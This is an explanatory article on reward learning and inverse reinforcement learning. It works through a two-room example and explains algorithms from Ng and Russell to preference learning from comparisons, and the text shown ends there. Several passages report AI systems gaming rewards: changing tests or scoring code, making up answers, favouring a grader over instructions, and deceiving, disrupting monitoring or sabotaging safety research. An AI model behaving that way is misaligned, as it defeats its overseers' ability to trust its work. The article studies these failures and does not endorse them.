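# Reward learning theory and inverse reinforcement learning as a route to value alignment

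## The problem of learning what people want from what they do

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what someone wants, from evidence such as the person's behaviour, their comparisons between options, or other feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is reward learning from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward, whereas IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

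Engineers mostly use IRL for modest purposes. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists helicopter manoeuvres learned from an expert pilot, route prediction for taxis, and robots that avoid hitting pedestrians as they move among them. Some AI safety researchers hope that a machine could also use IRL to work out what people value by observing them and then pursue it, so that nobody would have to write human values down correctly in advance. Getting an AI system to pursue what people really want is the problem of value alignment. IRL is a route to it only if the inferred reward is right, or close enough that pursuing it hard does no great harm.

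### Why people do not just write the reward down

A designer can write the reward for chess in one line, with a fixed amount for a win and nothing for a loss. Rewards for most other tasks are harder to write. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway behind another car. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction, and −1 for an action that drives them apart. But this reward leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting in too close ahead of the next one. The designer has to add a term for each of these and weight every term against the others.

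Specialists also make mistakes when they design reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving and found that flaws were common. Designers very often chose their rewards by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the car behaved as they wanted, but this corrects the reward only for situations somebody thought to try.

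A small error in an agent's learned values can also do large damage, because an agent that maximises will seek the state it rates highest, even if that rating is wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches, and so four possible settings. People value the setting where both trains run straight at 0.9, the two that divert one train at 0.7 and 0.4, and the one where the trains collide at 0. An agent that matches these values on the first three settings but values the collision at 1.0 is wrong about only one setting, yet it will choose the collision. The general theorem covers a world with finitely many states, which people rate between 0 and 1, with not all ratings equal and none as high as 1. In such a world, any test that accepts a value function with even one wrong state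 will also accept some function whose unlimited optimisation drives human value to its minimum. This worst-case result shows that such a function can pass the test, but does not estimate how often training would produce one.

Reward hacking has a long record in practice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a simulated boat sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. Newer cases involve language models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of goblin metaphors in the company's models partly to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, for which the company had unknowingly rewarded talk of such creatures. That habit was harmless, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, described a more serious problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), where models raised their scores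 on programming tasks by changing the tests or the scoring code.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause of specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, a file in a batch of tasks was empty, but the automatic check tested only the format of the answer, and some models made one up. Every frontier model they tried, mostly from 2025, exploited its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four open-weights models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and found that the rate of such exploits rose by 32% to 170%. Optimising harder against a written reward therefore seems to make its gaps matter more, although Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models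 exploit gaps more often.

Inferring objectives from behaviour looks attractive because hardly any driver could state the right weights for a merge, but drivers merge every day, and there are datasets of them doing it. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2022) argues that machine learning took off because learning an algorithm is often easier than writing it, yet designers still write most objectives by hand. Reward learning extends this approach to the objective. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Nate Soares's name for the broad challenge, the value learning problem.

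### Two rooms and the terms of the theory

The theory models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each such step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

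A world with two rooms, A and B, is enough to illustrate these. The state is the room the agent is in. The actions are "stay" and "move", and both always succeed, so, for instance, $\tau(B \mid A, \text{move}) = 1$. The true reward, which expresses what the person wants, is 1 for any step that ends in B and 0 for any step that ends in A.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Here it is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step ahead and as 0.81 two steps ahead. The total reward of a whole history is

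$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. We write $J(\pi)$ for the total that policy $\pi$ earns on average, over the chances of where it starts and what happens afterwards. Two further functions break this average down. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

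$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

A star marks the values under the best policy, and $V^*(s)$ is simply the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ available in $s$.

The best policy in the two rooms is to go to B and stay there. Someone who stays in B receives $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Someone who moves from A to B receives 1 for that step plus the value of being in B, discounted once, for a total of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. Each room is therefore worth 10. The values of the other actions are as follows.

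| Room | Action | Reward now | Discounted value of next room | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 1 | 0.9 × 10 | 10 |
| A | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0.9 × 10 | 10 |
| B | move | 0 | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |

In both rooms, the better action is worth exactly 1 more than the worse one, because an agent that makes a single mistake loses one reward and can correct itself on the next step. An agent that keeps making the mistake loses more. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, the best policy earns 10 on average, never moving and always moving each earn 5, and going to A and staying there earns 0.

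An observer doing IRL does not see the rewards. In the standard version, the observer knows the rooms, the actions, the transition function and the discount factor. The observer watches the person move from A to B and stay there, and has to infer the rewards of 1 and 0. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function relates to what they do. The simplest model is that people act optimally, but even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

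### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

The question is older than machine learning. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost the controller minimises, which penalises deviations by their square. Control theorists still call this problem inverse optimal control.

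Economists approached the same problem through revealed preference, the idea of inferring people's preferences from their choices. Cao and colleagues trace this idea through the 1970s, from Keeney and Raiffa's work on one-off choices with immediate outcomes to Thomas Sargent's study of how firms' demand for labour changes over time. Dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics closest to IRL, estimates utilities from sequences of choices in which each choice affects later ones. In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar published a result in this field that Cao and colleagues acknowledge is similar to their own.

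Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, and argued that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward behind it still holds. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and gave the first algorithms for choosing among them. They named two uses, which place very different demands on the inferred reward: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

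### Imitating people and learning their values

An inferred reward can be good enough to make a helicopter fly as an expert pilot would, even if it differs from the pilot's own. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

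Learning someone's values is a stricter goal, because the inferred preferences must capture the person's true intentions as faithfully as possible. Skalse and Abate (2024) say they wrote *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mainly with this goal in mind. Assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows, have the same goal.

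The two rooms show why the difference matters. Suppose an algorithm has learned a reward that gives 1 for choosing "move" in A or "stay" in B, whatever the result, and 0 for any other choice. As long as the actions work normally, this learned reward agrees with the true one on every step that can occur, and an agent trained on it behaves perfectly. Now suppose the actions' effects are swapped, so that "move" leaves the agent where it is and "stay" takes it to the other room. A person who wants to be in B would now choose "stay" in A and "move" in B. The agent keeps making its old choices and ends every step in A. Whichever room it starts in, its total is 10 under the learned reward but 0 under the true one, which is the worst possible.

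Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a government that relies on a model fitted only to past behaviour will misjudge the effect of a new policy. Cao and colleagues make the same point about IRL: predicting what people do in a changed environment can require knowing the specific rewards they face. A learned reward function is also harder to check than imitation, because an observer can see the result of imitation but no kind of data shows a reward function directly. In the crossed-wires case, nothing in the original environment would have revealed the error.

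### Skalse's case for a theory

Nobody can check a learned reward directly against the true one, so Joar Skalse wants to use mathematics to show that a method finds the true reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks in what language people should express goals to machines, and how similar two reward functions must be before maximising one is acceptable by the standard of the other. It also asks which learning methods converge on a good reward given unlimited data, how badly they fail when their assumptions about people are false, and how best to optimise a reward that probably contains errors. Skalse hopes this work will produce quantitative guarantees whose assumptions others can audit. He does not think purely empirical testing can give adequate assurance for very powerful systems, and he thinks interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained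 models, is moving too slowly to provide it.

Skalse argues that language models have not made reward learning theory obsolete, even though they learn mostly by predicting text and users can tell them what to do in plain words. A chess program that learns from the games of strong players can match them, and perhaps beat them slightly by combining the best of many. To invent strategies that no person knows and outclass every human player, it needs something like reward maximisation. In Skalse's view, this is the only way to give a machine a goal without limiting it to what people already know how to do. The theory doesn't depend on any particular training algorithm, because "reinforcement learning" also names the problem of making a sequence of decisions towards a goal, and results about that problem apply to any system that faces it. Skalse compares this to game theory, which helps explain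 conflicts between parties who have never computed an equilibrium.

When Skalse wrote, language models mainly automated things people could already do, and the reward step in their training seemed dispensable. Skalse expected rewards to become important again later, and they already have. The reasoning models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. This supports the claim that rewards matter, but it gives weaker support to the claim that machines should infer them from people, because somebody could write down a reward for a correct answer, just as they could for a win at chess. The case for inference has to rest on goals that can't be checked this way.

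Within the agenda, Skalse gives IRL special attention, partly because records of human behaviour are far more plentiful than comparisons and ratings, which require someone to make a judgment. But a perfectly accurate behavioural model is out of reach, since it would have to describe completely how human preferences produce human action. IRL may still be feasible if a mostly accurate model yields a mostly accurate reward, but if slight errors in the model can produce large errors in the reward, Skalse concludes that "we should probably give up on IRL". Skalse also considers the question hard enough that work on it should improve the theory as a whole, and thought a mathematical theory of how to specify goals was realistic within one to three years. That was optimistic, and such a theory could just as well prove that some popular methods do not work.

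### A right reward and a wrong goal

Even if reward learning recovers the true reward, a system trained on it may pursue something else. Researchers call the match between the training objective and what people want outer alignment, and the match between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues inner alignment. Training adjusts the system towards whatever scores well in the situations that come up during training, without building the reward function into the system. Outer alignment therefore doesn't guarantee inner alignment, because more than one goal may score well in those situations.

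Suppose an agent is trained on the true reward while a lamp is in room B. The goals "go to B" and "go to the light" both earn 10 from either room, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. If the lamp is then moved to A, an agent that learned "go to the light" walks to A and stays there for a total of 0, even though the reward was correct throughout. In *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes the general danger that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. A misspecified reward is only one of the causes it lists, along with shifts in the inputs and failures of human oversight.

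Rogero reports an experiment that comes close to showing the problem in a real system. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wanted to find out how OpenAI's model o3 would act when human instructions conflicted with the grading algorithm. They fine-tuned it on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and about what the grader rewards. The model strongly favoured satisfying the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Such a system does what people want only as long as the grader rewards it. With better reward learning, the grader would more often reward what people want, but the system's goal would stay the same.

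Skalse concedes that the agenda does not help with inner alignment, and that inner alignment may be the bigger problem, though this is unclear. The agenda may help a little, however. Rogero also cites Anthropic's finding that models which learned to exploit flawed rewards went on to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research at drastically higher rates. If flaws in the reward can make a system behave worse in other ways, a reward with fewer flaws should remove at least one source of bad goals.

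## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour, a description of the environment and a behavioural model. It may return a single reward function, a probability distribution over reward functions, or only a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator. The methods differ mainly in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour, and in whether they allow for the demonstrator's mistakes.

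### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's original method, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. In its simplest version, the observer knows the whole policy and the reward depends only on the state, so the two-room example has only two unknowns, $r_A$ and $r_B$, the rewards for a step that ends in A and a step that ends in B.

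A policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays. In every state, the observed action must be worth at least as much as any other action, supposing that the demonstrator goes back to the policy afterwards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition as

$$\big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a.$$

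Here $R$ is the list of state rewards, $P_\pi$ is the table of next-state probabilities under the observed policy, $P_\pi(s)$ is its row for state $s$, and $P_a(s)$ is the row that action $a$ would give. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, so it converts rewards for single states into long-run totals. The difference between the rows compares where the observed action leads with where $a$ leads.

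In the two-room example, arriving in B and staying there is worth $10\,r_B$. Arriving in A is worth $r_A + 9\,r_B$, because the demonstrator moves to B at the next step. Both inequalities therefore reduce to $r_B - r_A \ge 0$, and any reward function that gives B at least as much reward as A satisfies them. This includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

To pick one reward from this set, Ng and Russell added two preferences of their own. The observed policy should beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and the rewards should be small. Together these give a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

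$$\text{maximise } \sum_s \min_a \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of each reward. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of large rewards. With a cap of 1, the two rooms give the objective $2(r_B - r_A) - \lambda(|r_A| + |r_B|)$. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the answer is $r_B = 1$ and $r_A = -1$. If it is above 2, the answer is zero everywhere. The first answer has the preference the right way round, but nothing in the demonstrations showed that the person dislikes A. The −1 comes entirely from the preference for wide margins.

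The observer may also have to estimate the transition function from samples, and a reward inferred from those estimates may not make the observed policy optimal in the real environment. Komanduru and Honorio give conditions under which it does. They replace the objective with one from support vector machines, a method for separating two groups of points by the widest gap. They also assume that some reward, with absolute values summing to 1, makes the observed action better than any other in every state by at least a fixed margin. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the number of samples needed grows as $n^2\log(nk)$ divided by the square of the margin. If the margin is zero, no finite number of samples is enough, because the slightest error in the estimated transitions can make the problem unsolvable.

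The formula's constants are very large. For the two rooms, it requires about 27 million samples for 95% confidence, even if a sample is equally likely to reach either room. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer should be enough in practice.

### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng tried to match the expert's performance, which let them avoid choosing among rewards. They describe each state by $k$ features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are the average discounted totals of each feature it accumulates, so its expected total discounted reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$.

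It follows that if a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its total reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The algorithm does not need to know which of these vectors is the right one. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
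3. Stop if that margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The algorithm outputs a collection of policies. A designer can test them by hand and choose one. Alternatively, the machine can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's. A simpler version of the algorithm replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a geometric projection, and it converged slightly faster in tests on a 128-by-128 grid.

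In the two-room example, suppose the features record which room each step ends in. The expert's feature expectations are 0 for A and 10 for B. If the first policy is to go to A and stay there, its expectations are 10 and 0. The projection version subtracts these from the expert's to get weights of −10 for A and 10 for B. The best policy for these weights is to go to B, which matches the expert's expectations exactly, so the algorithm stops. The policy is perfect, although the weights are again not the true ones.

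Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of rounds and demonstrations the algorithm needs. The number of rounds grows as $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$, up to a logarithmic factor, and $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. Coming within 1 of the expert's 10 in the two rooms with 95% confidence takes about 1,750 demonstrations, although one would be enough if nothing were random. The expert does not have to be optimal, since the algorithm matches whatever level the expert reaches. The choice of features matters more, because if the true reward contains something they leave out, the loss grows in proportion to the largest amount left out at any state. The guarantee therefore offers little protection for something people care about a great deal if the features omit it.

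### Three models of how people choose

Real demonstrators are inconsistent. Suppose the person in the two rooms ends up in B after 73 of 100 choices, with the same proportion whichever room they start in. An optimal agent uses two different actions in the same state only if they are equally good. If we assume the person is optimal, we must therefore conclude that $r_A = r_B$ and that they do not care which room they are in. This seems wrong, because they chose B much more often than A.

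Skalse and Abate call three behavioural models standard, because most IRL algorithms assume one of them. An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest value $Q^*(s,a)$. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At 0 the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the behaviour approaches the optimal model. The maximum causal entropy model assumes instead that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step. The bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the choice, a measure of its unpredictability. The resulting policy has the same exponential form,

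$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^S(s,a')/\alpha\big)},$$

but with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$:

$$Q^S(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

The two models differ in what they assume about later steps. $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the person acts perfectly from then on, even though the Boltzmann model predicts further mistakes. $Q^S$ accounts for the later randomness and adds a bonus for it. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who might miss a connection could sensibly prefer the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this.

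The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models can disagree about simple cases. If two corridors lead to the same place, and one has a single exit while the other has two equally good exits, a Boltzmann-rational person picks each corridor half the time. With $\alpha = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum causal entropy demonstrator picks the corridor with two exits about 65% of the time, only because it offers a choice later. An observer who assumed this demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly infer that the reward favors that corridor.

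In the two rooms they agree. The better action is worth exactly 1 more than the worse one under both Q-functions, so with $\beta$ or $\alpha$ set to 1 both models predict that the person takes it with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. Working backwards from the record gives an estimate of the reward. The ratio of the two probabilities is $\exp(\beta(r_B - r_A))$, so

$$r_B - r_A = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{73}{27} \approx \frac{0.99}{\beta}.$$

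With $\beta = 1$ the inferred gap is 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. But if the person is ten times as reliable, so that $\beta = 10$, the same choices imply a gap of only 0.1. Analysts cannot tell from choices alone whether people care more or choose more carefully, so they usually fix $\beta$ at 1 and express the gap in those units. If the person chose correctly 100 times out of 100, the estimated gap would be infinite.

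### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidate rewards and give each a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which expresses what rewards seem plausible before any demonstration, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed choices under the Boltzmann model:

$$P(R\mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_t \pi_R(a_t\mid s_t).$$

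Suppose the prior for the gap $r_B - r_A$ is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After 73 good choices in 100, the most probable gap is 0.95, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. After only 7 in 10, the formula without a prior would give 0.85, and the prior lowers this to 0.58. The choices depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so the observer's beliefs about their level do not change. The linear programme, by contrast, gave room A a reward of −1, a specific level that the choices do not support. A machine that acts on the whole distribution can also identify where its estimates are still uncertain.

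The drawback is the amount of computation required. In most environments the distribution has no simple formula, so algorithms sample from it by moving from one candidate reward to another and spending more time on the probable ones. Checking a candidate requires $Q^*$, and finding $Q^*$ means solving a full planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples candidate Q-values instead. Computing a reward from Q-values requires only the Bellman equation, which takes far less computation than finding Q-values from a reward. The method scales better than PolicyWalk, the earlier sampling algorithm, and is the first sampling method of this kind to handle continuous state spaces.

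### The likelihood and its gradient

Brian Ziebart's approach finds the single reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the approach and applied it to noisy records of real navigation and driving. Many distributions of behaviour match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, because any other choice would assume a pattern the data do not support. The later causal version measures the randomness of each choice given only what the demonstrator has seen so far, which makes it suitable for environments where chance affects the outcome.

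Under this model, the log-likelihood of a record is

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_t\big[Q^S(s_t,a_t) - V^S(s_t)\big], \qquad V^S(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Each term compares the action the person took with the soft value of the state. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the environment has no chance in it, the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is very simple:

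$$\nabla_w \log P(\text{data}\mid w) \;\propto\; \hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w).$$

The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward weights. It solves for the policy those weights imply, computes that policy's expected feature totals, and moves the weights along the difference between the expert's feature totals and the expected ones. It then repeats these steps with the new weights.

With the 100 choices in the two rooms, the algorithm can start from a gap of 0. The model then predicts 50 arrivals in B, but the record has 73, so the gap should rise. At a gap of 0.5 the model predicts 62. At 0.99 it predicts 73, so the gradient is zero and the algorithm stops, at the same estimate as before. It stops when the feature expectations match, which was also Abbeel and Ng's criterion, but here the model yields one policy instead of a collection.

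*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* represents the reward as a flexible function of the features instead of a weighted sum, and adds to the likelihood a term for how plausible that function is. The simple gradient and many of the guarantees no longer apply, because they depend on the weighted sum.

### How much data the estimate needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how quickly maximum causal entropy estimates improve with more demonstrations. Their objective, slightly different from maximum likelihood, is to find the reward that minimizes the gap between the expert's performance and the best policy's, with the entropy bonus included. The two objectives give the same answer if data is unlimited or the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, they differ by a term that depends on which random transitions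 happened to occur in the demonstrations. That term can give the likelihood several separate peaks, where an algorithm may get stuck, while the other objective remains convex and has no false optima.

Their main theorem assumes tasks of fixed length, a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and features informative enough that different weight vectors always produce different behaviour. Once the number of demonstrations $n$ is large enough, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$. The divergence between the expert's distribution of behaviour and the learned one, in excess of what the best weights would leave, falls at the same rate. Earlier results for comparable measures of imitation gave a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. A hundred times as much data therefore shrinks the bound on the excess divergence a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for the earlier bounds.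 The unsquared error in the weights shrinks tenfold. In the example of the two rooms, the typical error in the gap is about 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.023 after 10,000.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the deterministic case when the model is correct. Whether any algorithm can need this little data and also run fast in stochastic environments is an open question. The theorem still holds if the demonstrator does not follow the model, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights, which may not express what the person wants.

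Plain imitation, which copies the expert's policy directly by fitting a model that predicts the expert's action in each state, reaches the same $d/n$ rate when $d$ features describe the policy well. By this standard, IRL is the better choice only when the reward is simple and the policy it produces is complicated.

### Estimation by ordinary prediction

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that common prediction tools can handle most of the reward inference. It starts from the fact that, in the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha = 1$, the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities, treated as a reward, explains the behaviour perfectly. In the two rooms, this "log-policy" reward is −0.31 for going to B and −1.31 for going to A.

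To turn it into a more meaningful reward, the analyst must add a normalisation, an assumption that pins down the average reward in each state under some reference policy $\nu$. In the simplest case, one action in each state has a known reward, often zero for doing nothing. The algorithm, GenPQR, then has these steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the person's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
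2. Estimate the long-run value of the reference policy $\nu$ with this logarithm, less the assumed average reward, as the reward. This takes a series of regressions, each using the previous one's predictions for the next state.
3. In each state, subtract the average of these values under $\nu$ and add back the assumed average reward.

If the analyst assumes that ending a step in A has zero reward, the procedure gives a reward of 1 for going to B, which is correct. It sounds just as natural to assume that "stay" has zero reward in both rooms, but then the procedure gives 10 for moving into B, −10 for leaving it and 0 for staying there. Both answers predict exactly the same behaviour, so the regressions can't show which assumption is true, and the analyst has to know it from elsewhere.

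Given a correct normalisation, the error in the reward falls as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate holds when the classifiers and regressions have limited complexity, with an extra error term if the regressions cannot represent the values well. The data must also cover the states and actions that the reference policy would visit, and the demonstrator must take every action with some minimum probability. The bound gets worse as that minimum shrinks, so the guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator who rarely errs.

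In simulations, GenPQR had lower error than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from the records of one reference action. With 200 demonstrations in which that action was rare, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common reference action, the errors were close, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. GenPQR's advantage grew with the number of actions. At 40 actions, its error stayed below 0.5, while DeepPQR's was above 4. The simulated environment was built so that the behavioural model was true.

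van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add error bars. Their targets are quantities that depend on the reward, such as how much better off the person would be under a different policy. Comparing two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor does not even require a normalisation. Under the log-policy reward, always going to B earns −3.1 and always going to A earns −13.1, a difference of 10, just as under the true reward.

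Flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and the transitions are biased, and the bias carries over into the result. The method computes a first estimate from them and then adds a correction that removes the leading part of the bias. The remaining bias depends on products and squares of the errors in the policy and transition estimates, so each of these can converge fairly slowly and the final estimate will still have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, valid confidence intervals in large samples and the smallest variance that any regular method could achieve. These guarantees require independent demonstrations, a finite set of actions that all have some minimum probability, a known discount factor, and preliminary estimates that are accurate enough and come from separate data. The reward can take any bounded form.

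The results apply equally to economists' models of dynamic discrete choice, because the two fields use the same formula for choice probabilities. Economists explain the formula differently. They assume that the person always chooses the option with the highest value, and that this value includes a random term, drawn anew at each moment, which the person sees and the analyst does not. If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values, the person goes to B 73% of the time, as before.

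The right way to help the person depends on why they made the 27 trips to A. If the trips were mistakes, the person earns about 7.3 in total when left alone, and a machine that always takes them to B raises this to 10. If the trips had good reasons that the analyst could not see, and those hidden attractions average zero for each option, the person was already earning about 13.1, and the same machine would lower this to 10. The data and the inferred reward are the same in both cases.

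## Inferring a reward from comparisons and other feedback

Demonstrations help only if somebody can do the task. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can watch two attempts and say which looks more like one. Researchers therefore also infer rewards from comparisons, and this is how learned rewards came to be used in training language models. The statistics are almost the same as for the choices in the two rooms, except that the person chooses from a different set of options.

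### A reward from pairwise choices

The usual behavioural model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two options have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person prefers option 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula is also the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and only two options, so the 73% is the same number as before.

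Suppose a rater compares two three-step clips from the two rooms. In one the agent goes to B and stays there, and in the other it stays in A. Without discounting, the clips are worth 3 and 0, so a rater who fits the model prefers the B clip 95% of the time. With one-step clips, this falls to 73%.

To fit a reward, the analyst looks for the one that makes the recorded judgements most probable. If the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ in each comparison, the probability of the whole record is the product of the terms $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the problem into minimising a loss:

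$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big).$$

With 100 one-step comparisons, of which B won 73, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.58 at a gap of 0.99, the same estimate that the demonstrations gave. At a gap of 2 it rises to 0.67, because the model now assigns too low a probability to the 27 judgements in favour of A. When the reward is a neural network, each pair changes the network in proportion to the probability it assigned to the option the rater rejected. A pair ranked wrongly by a gap of 3 therefore produces a change about twenty times as large as a pair ranked correctly by the same gap.

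### Learning a backflip from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea to deep reinforcement learning. Their system simultaneously trained a policy on the current reward estimate, collected a person's comparisons between pairs of one- or two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and refitted the reward network to all the comparisons so far. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of a preference never exceeded 95%, however large the gap in estimated reward between the clips.

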